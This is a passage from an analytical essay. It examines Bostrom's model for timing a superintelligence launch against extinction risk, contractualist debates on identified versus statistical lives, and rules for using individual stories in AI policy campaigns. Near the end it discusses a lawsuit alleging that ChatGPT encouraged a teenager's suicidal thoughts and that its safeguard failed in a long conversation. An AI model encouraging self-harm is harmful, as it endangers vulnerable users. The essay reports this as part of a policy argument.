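Most published estimates of the risk are much lower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites 20% from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 10% to 25% from Amodei, although both figures are for catastrophe in general, which need not mean extinction. In this simple model, launching is the better choice under either estimate.

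The 97% comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. The table below changes one assumption at a time. Bostrom himself discusses discounting, diminishing returns and the 20-year gain. The other rows test his assumption about cures.

| Assumption changed | Risk below which launching lengthens expected life, or raises its value |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Cures arrive ten years after launch | 96% |
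| Diminishing returns from extra years of life | 93% |
| Only a 10% chance that success brings 1,400-year lives | 77% |
| People value future years 3% less for each year they lie ahead | 44% |
| Success adds only 20 years of life | 33% |
| Only a 1% chance that success brings 1,400-year lives | 25% |

A slow start for the cures makes little difference, because most people would still live to receive them. Whether the cures come at all matters much more. Bostrom thinks 1,400 years is a conservative figure, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But a reader who gives radical life extension a 1% chance, even with a safe superintelligence, should not accept a 30% risk of extinction for it.

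*Discounting* means giving less weight to benefits the later they come. At 3% a year, the later centuries of a 1,400-year life count for almost nothing, while a death next year counts almost in full. *Diminishing returns* mean that ten more years are worth less to someone who already expects 1,390 than to someone who expects 30. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. He takes a value for this effect from health economics, under which a life 35 times as long is about 14 times as valuable.

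### How long to wait

Most people who could launch an AI system now could also launch it later. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people die of other causes in the meantime. Suppose launching now carries a 50% risk of catastrophe, and safety work reduces that risk by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by 5 percentage points. About 2.5% of people die during that year, and each loses a 50% chance of a very long life, a loss equivalent to about 1.25 percentage points of risk. Waiting is worthwhile until the yearly reduction in risk shrinks to match the yearly loss.

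Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the risk today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. The formula gives these waiting times:

| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
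|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

In the model, the longest waits come when the risk is high and safety work makes moderate progress. Waits are shorter when progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, and when it is very slow, because waiting does little to reduce the risk. In one very slow case in the table, the best choice is to launch immediately, despite a 50% chance of killing everyone. Considerable risk remains even when waiting is best. With progress of 10% a year, the risk at launch is still about 19% in every case where the best choice is to wait.

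Small changes in values can reverse the advice. If the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 8 months without discounting and 2.6 years with a 3% discount. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life now, the best choice is to launch immediately. Diminishing returns lengthen the wait again.

Bostrom also doubts that safety work will progress at a steady rate. Until researchers have a system capable of superintelligence, they can study only its predecessors. Once they have it, he expects very fast progress for weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year and much slower progress after that. He therefore thinks a pause once the system exists would improve safety more than an equally long pause today. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": develop the system quickly, then be ready to wait for months or a few years before releasing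 it widely.

In his most detailed model, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, but developers test it repeatedly as they improve it. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. The tests can reveal a terrible system but cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They are also useless unless whoever controls the launch is willing to delay it after a bad result.

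Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. It leaves out the interests of future generations and assumes that a single decision-maker could set the launch date. A real pause might come too early, drive research into secret or military projects, or become permanent. He is least worried about a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. He worries more about an international ban, which might never end and might require dangerous powers to enforce.

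### Replies to Bostrom

The most important omission is people not yet born. They will never exist if humanity dies out, but they could still exist after a delay of a few decades. Bostrom showed in 2003 that when future people are counted, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. Even someone who cares much less about the future than that could reject the waiting times in the table. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, people who would give up a tenth of their own expected lifespan for later generations could wait about 20 years instead of 9, which would reduce the risk at launch from 19% to 6%.

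In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom objects mainly to the lack of consent. A heart patient can refuse an operation, but nobody could opt out of an AI launch that might kill everyone. He concedes that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and asks instead for a solid majority of the world's population. Waiting is also imposed on people without their consent, including dying patients who would gladly take the risk. But a launch that kills everyone is irreversible, while a decision to wait can be reconsidered each year, so it is reasonable to ask for broader agreement for launching than for waiting.

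Haggstrom also doubts that people want what the model assumes. He guesses that most would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, though neither he nor Bostrom has a survey on the question. The model measures how long and how well people live, but leaves out any wish they have for humanity to continue or for the world to stay recognizable. It also assumes that immediate death is the worst possible result, which excludes a future where AI or the people who control it keep others alive in misery.

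People would not gain equally from an early launch. In the simple model with a 3% discount rate, someone with ten years left to live should accept a risk of up to 76%, but someone with 60 years left should accept only 34%. Bostrom acknowledges such conflicts and concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier date. Giving extra weight to the worst-off would therefore shorten the wait. That conclusion holds only if the poor receive the treatments. If only one person in ten received them, the average person's break-even risk would fall to 77%, as in the table, and the other nine would face the danger without benefiting.

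The average outcome of a choice can also hide what it does to people. Bostrom notes that his risk figure can represent the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the survivors 1,400 years of life would then score the same as a 97% chance of killing everybody. Hardly anyone would approve of the first, yet it is arguably better, because some people survive to have descendants. Bostrom doesn't claim that a 97% risk is acceptable, and his later models add considerations that the simple one lacks. But Haggstrom objects that Bostrom can disown any reckless conclusion as a mere calculation while readers take it as advice. This is partly fair, because Bostrom follows his disclaimer with a slogan about moving quickly.

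Many medical benefits don't require superintelligence. The system that ranked adalimumab and the software that found Keane's clot do narrow jobs, and a pause on the most powerful general models could exempt them. Bostrom accepts that progress of this kind would strengthen the case for waiting. If people became confident that treatments would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would carry about the same risk of death as a delay of less than ten years does now. He thinks this is more likely if superintelligence is still decades away.

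However, a pause would also slow some medical work. Bannon used a general chatbot, and companies such as Anthropic are applying their general models to biology, so taxes on data centers or limits on chips would slow medical uses along with others. The same models can also create new dangers. Bettelheim reports that Anthropic put strict biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5 after concluding that the model could significantly help somebody with bad intentions. A law could exempt medical research, but regulators would have to decide which work on a general model counts as medical.

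### Surgery and Russian roulette

Bostrom's comparison with surgery is an emotional appeal. One heart patient stands in for eight billion people. The patient has months to live and could gain many healthy years, so the reader wants the operation to go ahead. Bostrom adds that 170,000 people die every day and asks readers to imagine an Alzheimer's patient regrowing lost neurons. His opponents' favorite comparison, Russian roulette, is just as emotional, because the reader imagines a gun to their own head and gains nothing by surviving.

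The surgery comparison corrects that omission, since people who forgo superintelligence will still die of something, but it makes the choice seem more familiar than it is. When a patient dies in surgery, their family and the hospital's other patients survive, whereas superintelligence could kill everyone. A heart surgeon can also tell the patient how many people died in earlier operations, but no such record supports the 20% or 50% used in Bostrom's formula.

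## Whether a known person's life should count for more than a statistical one

Bostrom's formulas give every life the same weight, whether or not anyone knows whose life it is. Philosophers disagree about whether that is right, and several test their views on a case about a mine. Johann Frick's version appears in Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018). A miner called Jones is trapped underground and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could instead make the mine safer for the 100 other people who will ever work there, cutting each person's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. On average that would save two lives (100 × 0.02), but nobody can say whose.

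Chile faced a version of this question in August 2010, when a cave-in trapped 33 miners. In the essay collection *Identified versus Statistical Lives*, Daniels, Cohen and Eyal (2015) put the cost of the rescue at $10 million to $20 million. They point out that neither the mining companies nor the government had paid for many safety measures that would have been more cost-effective.

### The case for equal weight

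The two miners who would die in later accidents have names and families just as Jones does. Nobody knows yet which two they are, but their deaths would be just as bad for them. Someone who rescues Jones because he is the one they know about accepts one extra death on average.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues for counting lives this way in *Feeling Moral*, an essay that shares text with his better-known "Circular Altruism". He offers a choice between saving 400 people for certain and a 90% chance of saving 500. Most people take the 400, although the gamble saves 450 on average. But most people prefer the gamble when the same options are worded as 100 certain deaths or a 10% chance of 500 deaths. He also compares raising $700,000 for one bone marrow transplant with spending the same money on mosquito nets, which could prevent the deaths of some 200 children.

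The reversal shows that intuitions about certainty are unreliable. But because everyone in the gamble is anonymous, it doesn't show that Jones should get no priority. An example in *Whoever saves a single life* is closer to the mine case. A philanthropist can spend $10 million on a disease that kills all of the hundred people who have it, or on one that kills 10% of 100,000 people, with the same chance of finding a cure. Each patient with the first disease is in far greater danger, but following a rule of helping whoever is in most danger would mean trying to save 100 people instead of 10,000.

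Economists reach a similar position through the value of a statistical life, which they often estimate from the extra pay that workers accept for riskier jobs. The legal scholar Michael Duff puts the value regulators use at $13.1 million. At that value, the safety measure is worth $26.2 million and Jones's rescue $13.1 million. The Chilean rescue cost only about $300,000 to $600,000 per miner, so it would have been worthwhile even at a tenth of the American value. Someone who weighs all lives equally can approve of that rescue and still blame Chile for not buying the cheaper safety measures first.

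The price itself is disputed. One commenter on *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026) accepts that risky jobs pay more, but denies that the extra pay reveals how workers value their lives, because people routinely misunderstand small probabilities. Duff complains that the figure exists to justify refusing safety rules, and says this seems acceptable until the person at risk is you or someone you love. These are good objections to putting a dollar value on life, but they don't help the case for saving Jones. The choice at the mine requires no dollar value, because the same money saves either one person or, on average, two.

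### Comparing complaints one at a time

A deeper objection is that adding up benefits can justify terrible treatment of one person. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, retells an example by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. A worker in a television transmitter room is getting extremely painful electric shocks, and the only way to stop them is to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, which would upset millions of viewers. If their annoyance adds up, then with enough viewers the worker should be left in pain.

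Scanlon's theory, *contractualism*, avoids this result. It holds that an action is right if it can be justified to each person, meaning that it follows from a principle nobody could reasonably reject. Under this theory, we compare people's complaints one at a time, and no viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as the worker's.

Frick applies this to the mine. Given a choice between saving Ann from certain death and reducing Bob's risk of death from 3% to 1%, everybody would save Ann. Jones is in Ann's position, and each of the 100 other miners is in Bob's. No single miner has a complaint as strong as Jones's, and under the theory the 100 complaints can't be added together, so Jones should be rescued. This is *ex ante* contractualism, which measures complaints by people's chances at the time of the decision.

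*Ex post* contractualism is instead based on the complaints people will have once the outcome is known. A miner who later dies for want of the safety measure has lost as much as Jones would have. Scanlon allows numbers to break ties between equally strong complaints, so Frick concludes that the ex post view requires letting Jones die. Rüger, who prefers a version of that view, replies that two is only the average number of deaths the measure would prevent. It has about a 60% chance of saving two or more people, a 27% chance of saving one and a 13% chance of saving nobody. An ex post contractualist can take those odds into account and might still rescue Jones.

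Another of Frick's cases is more favorable to the ex ante view. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with a paralyzed leg. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. A parent who cared only about their own child would choose the second vaccine, and ex ante contractualism supports that choice. The ex post view favors the first, because about 1,000 children would otherwise die and each would have a stronger complaint than a child with a paralyzed leg. Following it would disable a million children, even though the second vaccine was beforehand the better option for every one of them. Hare (2016), in *Should we wish well to all?*, also argues for doing what is expectedly best for everybody, because many acceptable choices for individuals can make up a choice for a group. Scanlon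 himself abandoned the ex post view and credited Frick's work.

Rüger's main objection is that, on the ex ante view, whether someone is saved can depend on whether anyone knows who that person is. A villain holds 26 hostages and will either kill one of them or permanently disfigure the other 25, leaving each with a life 95% as good as before. If everyone knows that the one is Zeta, a contractualist must save her. If nobody knows which hostage it is, letting that person die gives each hostage a 1 in 26 chance of dying and a 25 in 26 chance of escaping unharmed. On a scale where full health is 10, that is an average of 9.62 for each hostage, compared with 9.52 if the one is saved. The ex ante view then lets someone die to spare others a much smaller injury, which is the kind of trade contractualism was meant to rule out.

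The same problem arises in the mine case. If a company knows that a gas will kill a particular worker, that worker has a complaint against certain death, but if it never tests anybody, every worker has only a weak complaint against a small risk. Frick answers that there are justifiable limits on what anyone must spend to find out, which excuses a company that skips a very expensive test but not one that avoids a cheap one. This answer doesn't help in the hostage case, because no test is available there.

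Steuwer proposes asking whether the victim is already determined, even if nobody can name them. The proposal builds on cases by Michael Otsuka in which a government must either cause one man to lose a leg or expose 40 million Californians to a deadly hazard. In one case, the hazard is dust that will kill the only Californian with a certain genetic predisposition. In another, a roulette wheel picks the victim at random. Otsuka would sacrifice the leg in both cases. Steuwer would do so only for the dust, because its victim already exists and faces certain death, while nobody faces more than a tiny risk before the wheel spins. Small and Loewenstein drew the same distinction between a family the charity had already chosen and one it had not. Jones is already determined as a victim, but most victims of future accidents probably are not.

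The ex ante view still has trouble with large numbers. If 1,000 other miners would benefit instead of 100, the safety measure would save 20 lives on average, but each miner's complaint would be as weak as before. Frick admits that the theory "goes too far" here and adds a second principle, that a much greater loss of life also matters. Rüger finds this ad hoc, since an ex post contractualist could deal with awkward cases the same way. Francis concludes that both popular versions fail, ex ante because it gives too much priority to identified victims and ex post because it doesn't respect the separateness of persons. Francis would sometimes prioritize preventing a small risk to many people over preventing certain harm to a few.

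The disagreement matters most when a tiny risk threatens a great many people. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* asks what a donor who moved money from malaria nets to preventing human extinction could say to a poor parent whose child may die as a result. Someone who adds up lives can point to the very large number at stake, but a contractualist has to find one person whose complaint is as strong as the parent's.

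### Concentrated risk

John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, describes a tension between two plausible principles, saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. One way to respect both is to give limited extra weight to people in great danger. Daniels uses the concentration of risk only to break ties. His rule would favor saving Jones over a safety measure that saved one life on average, but not over one that saved two.

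Stefánsson goes further in *Identified Person “Bias” as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances* and proposes that an improvement in someone's chance of survival matters more when that chance is low, much as a pair of shoes matters more to someone who has none. Stefánsson illustrates this by valuing each person's chance at its square root. Rescuing Jones raises his chance from 0 to 1, which is worth √1 − √0 = 1. The safety measure raises each other miner's chance from 0.97 to 0.99, which is worth √0.99 − √0.97 ≈ 0.0101. For 100 miners the total is about 1.01, so the safety measure is worth slightly more than rescuing Jones.

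| What the safety measure does | Lives saved on average | Equal weight | Ex ante complaints alone | Square root (Jones = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts risk from 3% to 2% for 100 miners | 1 | Tie | Rescue Jones | 0.51, rescue Jones |
| Cuts risk from 3% to 1% for 100 miners | 2 | Safety | Rescue Jones | 1.01, safety |
| Cuts risk from 50% to 48% for 100 miners | 2 | Safety | Rescue Jones | 1.40, safety |
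| Cuts risk from 3% to 1% for 1,000 miners | 20 | Safety | Rescue Jones | 10.1, safety |

With the square root, a statistical life among fairly safe miners counts for about half as much as Jones's. It counts for more than that in a very dangerous mine, where the other miners also have poor chances. Stefánsson welcomes this, and thinks poor countries with high death rates have less reason than rich ones to spend heavily on identified patients. The square root is only an example, and a different curve could reverse the result in the second row.

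Nir Eyal objects to any view on which it matters how risk is spread. In his example, someone at a British power station during the Blitz notices that one streetlamp is still lit, which makes the house beside it a target. Turning off the lamp would cost a lot of money and would only make the bombs fall on another house in the crowded city. Stefánsson's view gives a reason to pay for this even though it seems pointless, because the residents' risk would no longer be concentrated. Stefánsson accepts this somewhat counterintuitive result.

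Another consequence is harder to accept. Suppose a million people are about to die, and the money could either save a different person almost for certain or give each of the million a one-in-a-million chance of survival. The square root of one in a million is one in a thousand, so the million chances are worth 1,000 in total and the rescue is worth 1. Yet there is about a 37% chance that none of the million would be saved. Stefánsson defends favoring the million by warning against ignoring very small effects on very many people. But a miner in Jones's position could reasonably ask why the money should go to a plan that often saves no one instead of a rescue that is almost sure to work.

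### The duty of rescue

Many people would reject all this arithmetic. They think that anyone who can save a person from imminent death has a duty to do so, and that leaving Jones underground would mean abandoning him, while not buying better roof supports wouldn't mean abandoning anyone.

The philosopher Michael Slote bases a similar view on empathy, which people feel more strongly for a definite person in trouble now than for an indefinite one in the future. Slote thinks this both explains and justifies spending more on the definite person. Stefánsson doubts that Slote's view is compatible with the equal worth of all lives, because some people may attract nobody's empathy. If Jones were a disagreeable man with no friends, his claim to be rescued should be just as strong.

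*How (Not) to Argue for the Rule of Rescue* (2015), a chapter in the collection by Daniels and colleagues, argues that contractualism cannot justify a rule of rescue. It argues that values such as solidarity and community are more promising, though of limited relevance to dividing up health care budgets. A mining town that always sends rescuers assures its miners that they won't be abandoned, which also benefits the 100 who aren't trapped.

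Before the collapse, when each of the 101 miners was equally likely to be the one trapped, all of them, including Jones, had reason to prefer a rule that the town always pays for safety over a rule that it always pays for rescue. If the town always pays for rescue, the trapped miner lives and three of the other 100 die on average, so each miner's risk of death is 3/101, or about 3.0%. If it always pays for safety, the trapped miner and one other die on average, so each miner's risk is 2/101, or about 2.0%. Ex ante reasoning therefore favors rescuing Jones when applied after the collapse, but favors the safety measure when applied before it.

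Stefánsson considers a mine where a lottery decides who goes underground. He holds that the earlier equal chances don't cancel the trapped miner's claim, because after the collapse he faces certain death and the others don't. Jones can add that he never agreed to the safer rule, and that the town may have led him to expect a rescue. The calculation is a strong reason for governments to buy safety before anyone is trapped, but a weaker reason to let a trapped man die under a policy he never accepted.

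Officials who set general policies seldom face anyone in Jones's position. In *Trading off lives and livelihoods*, Bognar argues against replacing cost-benefit analysis with contractualism for decisions about lockdowns, which affect whole populations in many ways. Equal weight is most plausible for such decisions, which are made before anyone knows who will be in danger.

### Killing and failing to save

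Whichever option the town chooses, it fails to save somebody but doesn't kill anyone. Suppose instead that two miners are about to drown, and the only way to save them is to divert the water into the tunnel where Jones is standing. The choice is still between two lives and one, but many people who would buy the safety measure would refuse to drown Jones, because they think his right not to be killed is much stronger than any right to an expensive rescue.

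The distinction between killing people and failing to save them is separate from the one between known and statistical victims. If dust from a mine kills about two people a year in a nearby town, the owner is doing more than failing to save them, even if no doctor can tell which deaths the dust caused. The owner cannot defend the dust merely by showing that filtering it would cost more than the value economists put on two lives. That comparison might settle whether the owner has to pay to protect strangers from somebody else's dust.

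Hare rejects the moral importance of the distinction, or at least its influence on what a decent person should prefer. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Hare's *The Limits of Kindness*, the book starts from the idea that a minimally decent person sees any improvement in someone's welfare as a reason to prefer it. Hare then imagines a series of slightly different worlds, from one in which you fail to save Brian and Celia to one in which you kill Amy, and argues that a decent person should prefer the last.

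In her *Review of The Limits of Kindness* (2015), Elizabeth Harman points out that your causal relation to the deaths must change somewhere along the series, whether suddenly or gradually. That change could be a good reason to prefer the first world. Hare's answer is a version of the complaint that people who refuse to kill care too much about keeping their own hands clean. But someone who refuses to kill Amy may be thinking about Amy, who will live if they leave her alone.

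### Misfortune and wrongdoing

Jones needs rescuing just as badly whether an earthquake brought down the roof or the owner ignored an engineer's warning about it, but only in the second case has somebody wronged him. Hare (2012), in *Obligations to Merely Statistical People*, describes this kind of wrong as one where I do wrong and there is a person I wrong, for example by feeding you contaminated meat or ignoring your SOS. An owner who neglects the roof acts wrongly from the start, but who the victim is may not be settled until the roof collapses.

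A person harmed by a reasonable risk may still be owed something. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism, which judges a risk only by people's chances beforehand, cannot explain why victims of risky but socially beneficial practices should receive compensation. If the mine's risks were justifiable to Jones when he took the job, the theory gives him no obvious grounds for complaint when he is hurt.

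Suppose Jones dies and his sister is furious with the owner. Her anger is justified if the owner knew or should have known that the roof was unsafe, could have supported it at a reasonable cost, and caused Jones's death by not doing so. None of these conditions depends on how many miners die. Even if the mine had the best safety record in the country, citing it wouldn't answer her complaint, which is about what the owner did to her brother. Someone who gives all lives equal weight when deciding whom to save can still agree that the owner wronged him.

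Statistics can still help determine whether she is right about the facts. If roofs like this one fail often, the owner should have known the risk, but if they almost never fail, the owner may have a defense. Statistics matter even more if she also demands that every mine in the country close, because we can't tell from one death whether that would save lives.

The families of the two miners who die later may be angry too. If the owner spent the safety money on a yacht, they have the same kind of complaint as Jones's sister. If the money went to rescuing Jones, the owner can at least tell them that a man was about to die and that nobody then knew who else would. People who weigh all lives equally will think the rescue was the wrong choice, but few would call it contempt for the miners who died.

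## Rules of argument for using individual cases

Even if Jones's sister is right about what the mine owner did to her brother, legislators still have to decide what her testimony shows about other mines. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how much feeling should influence such decisions. Few want to exclude it altogether, so the practical problem is to find rules that let people tell these stories without misleading anyone.

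### Whether feeling belongs in public decisions

Bloom (2017), a psychologist, argues in *Is empathy overrated?* that empathy, meaning feeling what someone else feels, is a poor guide to policy. He compares it to a spotlight that picks out one or two people at a time, usually people who resemble us. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at a school in Newtown, Connecticut, in 2012, strangers sent the fairly wealthy town millions of dollars and so many toys that it needed hundreds of volunteers to store them. More schoolchildren were murdered in Chicago that year, but Bloom had never thought about them until he looked up the number.

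In an imaginary example, a faulty vaccine makes eight-year-old Rebecca Smith extremely ill, but a dozen other children would die if the vaccine program stopped. People who meet Rebecca's family will want to stop the program. They can't empathize with the dozen other children, because nobody knows which children would die.

Bloom's real example is Willie Horton, a convicted murderer who raped a woman in 1987 while on leave from a Massachusetts prison. Opponents used the case against the state's governor, Michael Dukakis, when he ran for president. Bloom thinks the leave program prevented more violence than it allowed, because reoffending in the state fell over 15 years and prisoners who had been on leave reoffended less than those who had not. People wary of memorable cases can accept a convenient statistic too quickly, and this evidence is weaker than Bloom suggests. Officials presumably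 gave leave to prisoners they considered less dangerous, who would have reoffended less anyway. Horton was also serving life without parole, and a state could keep the program but exclude such prisoners.

Bloom (2017), in *Empathy and Its Discontents*, recommends compassion instead of empathy, which he considers distinct from compassion and a worse motive for moral action. But compassion can be narrow too. Nussbaum, in *Compassion & terror*, retells Adam Smith's story of a European who would lie awake over losing a little finger but sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had swallowed China.

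The philosopher Martha Nussbaum defends compassion because it contains judgments that people can examine. Someone who feels compassion judges that the suffering is serious, that the victim does not fully deserve it, and that the victim matters to them. Any of these judgments can be wrong. A legislator who is moved by a teenager's death but not by a 36-year-old's could ask whether the adult was more to blame or merely less like the legislator's own children.

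The political theorist Sharon Krause goes further and argues that nobody can make decisions without feeling. In *How Deliberation Feels*, she cites studies of patients with damage to brain areas associated with emotion. Many can still list the costs and benefits of each option but struggle to choose one. Likewise, a legislator comparing two death tolls has to care about deaths before the comparison can matter. This shows that deliberation needs some feeling, but not that grief over one victim will improve a vote. Krause accepts that passions can make people less impartial. As a remedy, she proposes considering the concerns of everyone affected, and she points out in an essay for Rorotoko that we learn other people's concerns only if they tell us.

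Sabine Roeser, a philosopher who studies technological risk, thinks emotions can reveal values that a risk estimate leaves out. *Uncertainty, Risk and Moral Emotions*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes two mistakes she considers common. Governments may ignore public emotion and follow the experts' calculations, or they may give in to public emotion without debate, as she thinks Germany did when it decided to abandon nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011. She would have officials ask what people are worried about and then discuss whether the worry is justified. Enthusiasm for a technology is also an emotion, so officials should ask its supporters the same questions.

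*An Emotional Deliberation Approach to Risk* (Roeser and Pesch, 2016) describes a debate in Barendrecht, a Dutch town where the government planned to store carbon dioxide underground. Two ministers told residents at the start that the decision had already been made. The residents were furious, and the government eventually withdrew the plan. An estimate of the risk of a leak could not have resolved their complaint about unfair treatment, just as Waymo's crash rate could not resolve Fielder's complaint about consent.

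Roeser and Pesch offer eight guidelines for such debates, including treating experts and the public as equals and asking people what would make them less worried. They don't test whether the guidelines lead to better decisions. Asking people about their fears may reveal what they value, but it cannot show whether a danger is common.

Bloom's main objection is that empathy is insensitive to the number of people affected, and his critics do not claim otherwise. Both sides could accept a rule that people may use a story to raise a question but need other evidence to establish how many people it concerns. They would still disagree about whether emotion does more to inform judgment than to distort it, and nobody has measured that overall.

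### Testimony and respect

Rules about evidence can also silence people. Iris Marion Young argued in *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000) that a preference for calm, general argument favors educated speakers who are used to it. She defended storytelling as a way for others to explain experiences their listeners have never had. For example, women had no accepted way to complain about sexual harassment before the term existed. By telling each other what had happened at work, they came to recognize a shared problem that the law could address.

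Parents who spoke about chatbots described a harm that no official statistic recorded. Patients with rare diseases can be in the same position, because drug companies have little reason to study an illness that affects few customers. Young's argument gives both groups a claim to be heard, but their explanations of what happened may still be wrong.

Testimony can also earn a speaker respect. *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts* (Kubin, Puryear and colleagues, 2021) reports 15 studies, mostly with Americans. People expected to respect an opponent more for citing facts, but when they met actual arguments, they usually respected personal experience more. In one study, a researcher posing as a passerby discussed guns with 153 people in North Carolina, always taking the opposite view. People treated the researcher as more rational, and with more respect, after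 hearing a personal experience instead of facts.

People respected opponents more when they were closer to the harm. The average respect rating was 5.08 for opponents who had suffered harm themselves, 4.66 for those whose friend or relative had suffered and 4.21 for those who had only read about a victim. A bereaved parent may earn respect that a professional campaigner would not get by repeating the same story. Experience had no advantage when people already agreed or when the subject was not a moral one.

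These studies measured respect rather than persuasion. Kubin and colleagues suggest starting a conversation with personal experiences and introducing facts when it turns to the details of policy. A later paper by Kubin, Gray and von Sikorski, *Reducing Political Dehumanization by Pairing Facts With Personal Experiences*, reports four studies in two countries in which people could share facts and still increase tolerance if they added a personal experience. A witness who adds a base rate to a personal story therefore need not lose the respect that the story earns.

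In the last of the same research's 15 studies, people doubted an ordinary person's experience less than a scientist's own research. Axios' *Personal stories have power in political arguments* (2021) cites experts who warn that this trust can help misinformation spread. In October 1990, a 15-year-old Kuwaiti named Nayirah told members of the US Congress, in tears, that she had seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of incubators and leave them to die. Investigators later found no good evidence for the story. She was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador, and a public relations firm had arranged her testimony as part of a campaign for American military action.

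### When an appeal to pity is a fallacy

Nayirah's testimony is one of the cases in Walton's *Appeal to Pity*. Logic textbooks had often treated every appeal to pity as a fallacy, on the ground that feelings are irrelevant to whether a conclusion is true. Walton (1992) proposed instead that each appeal may be reasonable, weak or fallacious. A weak argument needs more support. Anyone who calls an argument fallacious has to use the speaker's words and their setting to show what is wrong with it.

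Hansen (2000), in *Logic and Misery*, sets out Walton's method. In one kind of appeal, the speaker claims that somebody needs help, that a particular action would help them, that the listener can take it and that doing so would not be too great a burden. If all this is true and we ought to help in such cases, the listener ought to act. A listener can question each claim. The appeal becomes a fallacy when the speaker uses a tactic to prevent those questions, such as twisting the argument, bringing in an irrelevant misfortune, exploiting the emotion of the moment or staging the scene.

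Appeals about AI usually seek help for people other than the one in the story. When parents ask for a ban on companion chatbots, listeners should therefore ask whether it would protect other children and what those children would lose. A politician who replies that nobody should argue with a grieving mother is blocking a fair question. Andreessen's word "murder" can also block fair questions, because it makes anyone who asks about the dangers of moving too fast sound like an accomplice.

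Hansen adds that an argument can be logically valid and still be a bad moral argument. People who follow every rule below may still disagree about the law, because logic cannot determine how much of a burden is too much.

### Eight rules

In 2020 Michael Blastland and colleagues published five rules for communicating evidence. They advise experts to inform people rather than persuade them, present benefits and harms without false balance, disclose uncertainty, describe the quality of the evidence, and correct likely misunderstandings in advance. The Communication Initiative adds that communicators should be clear about their motives and share their sources. Campaigners cannot follow the first rule, because persuasion is their job, but they can follow the other four and then recommend a policy.

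The first rule is to use individual cases to show that something happens and how it happens, never how often. Raine's messages may reveal a faulty safeguard, and one patient's remission shows that a drug can work. The number of such stories in the news doesn't measure how often these things happen, because it also depends on reporters, lawyers and publicists.

Campaigners who cite an individual case should also give the base rate, or admit that nobody knows it. They should also say what would probably have happened without the AI system, or without the law they blame for a delay, because the base rate doesn't show this.

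Another rule is that anyone who cites a case should explain how they chose it. Suppose one user in a million makes a remarkable recovery each year for reasons unrelated to AI. A company whose chatbot has 800 million users would have 800 such recoveries to choose from, and could publish two a day even if the chatbot had helped no one. Lawyers who look for deaths among the same users have the same advantage.

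If the victim is invented, the campaigner should label the story as fiction. This rule applies to an effective technique, since the most compelling story in Ward's experiment was the fictional one. The rule should also cover computer-generated photographs and characters combined from several real people. Bloom's example of Rebecca Smith follows the rule because he asks readers to imagine her.

The sixth rule is to count the people the other side is concerned about. Someone who proposes a ban should estimate whom the product helps, and someone who opposes the ban should estimate whom the product harms. Advocates should also hold rescues and deaths to the same standard, which they can test by imagining the opposite outcome. For example, a person who would not accept one recovery as proof that chatbots are safe should not accept one death as proof that they are dangerous.

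The last rule is to respect the bereaved. Parents should be free to describe their child without citing a suicide rate, so the organization or legislator who uses their story has the duty to supply the numbers. Campaigners should ask the family's permission and avoid guessing at its motives. Stories about suicide need extra care because they can cause harm. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2020) combined studies of news coverage and found that suicides rose by about 13% after reports of a celebrity's suicide. The World Health Organization advises journalists to leave out details of the method and say where readers can get help.

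### Two appeals rewritten

Appeals about Adam Raine and the Canadian surgeon with Castleman disease have broken several of these rules. For example, Padilla's office stated a disputed allegation as fact, and TechNet's headline referred to several patients when the surgeon was the only one.

An appeal about Raine that follows the rules might read:

> Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide. His parents, who have chosen to speak publicly, say in a lawsuit against OpenAI that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and no court has decided the case. We tell his story because the messages in the lawsuit, if accurate and in context, show a safeguard failing in a long conversation. We don't know whether he would have lived without ChatGPT, or how many deaths chatbots cause or prevent. Many thousands of users would die by suicide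 each year even if chatbots had no effect, and some people say a chatbot kept them alive. We ask legislators to make companies test their safeguards in long conversations, repair the faults they find and let independent investigators study deaths.

The surgeon's story could become:

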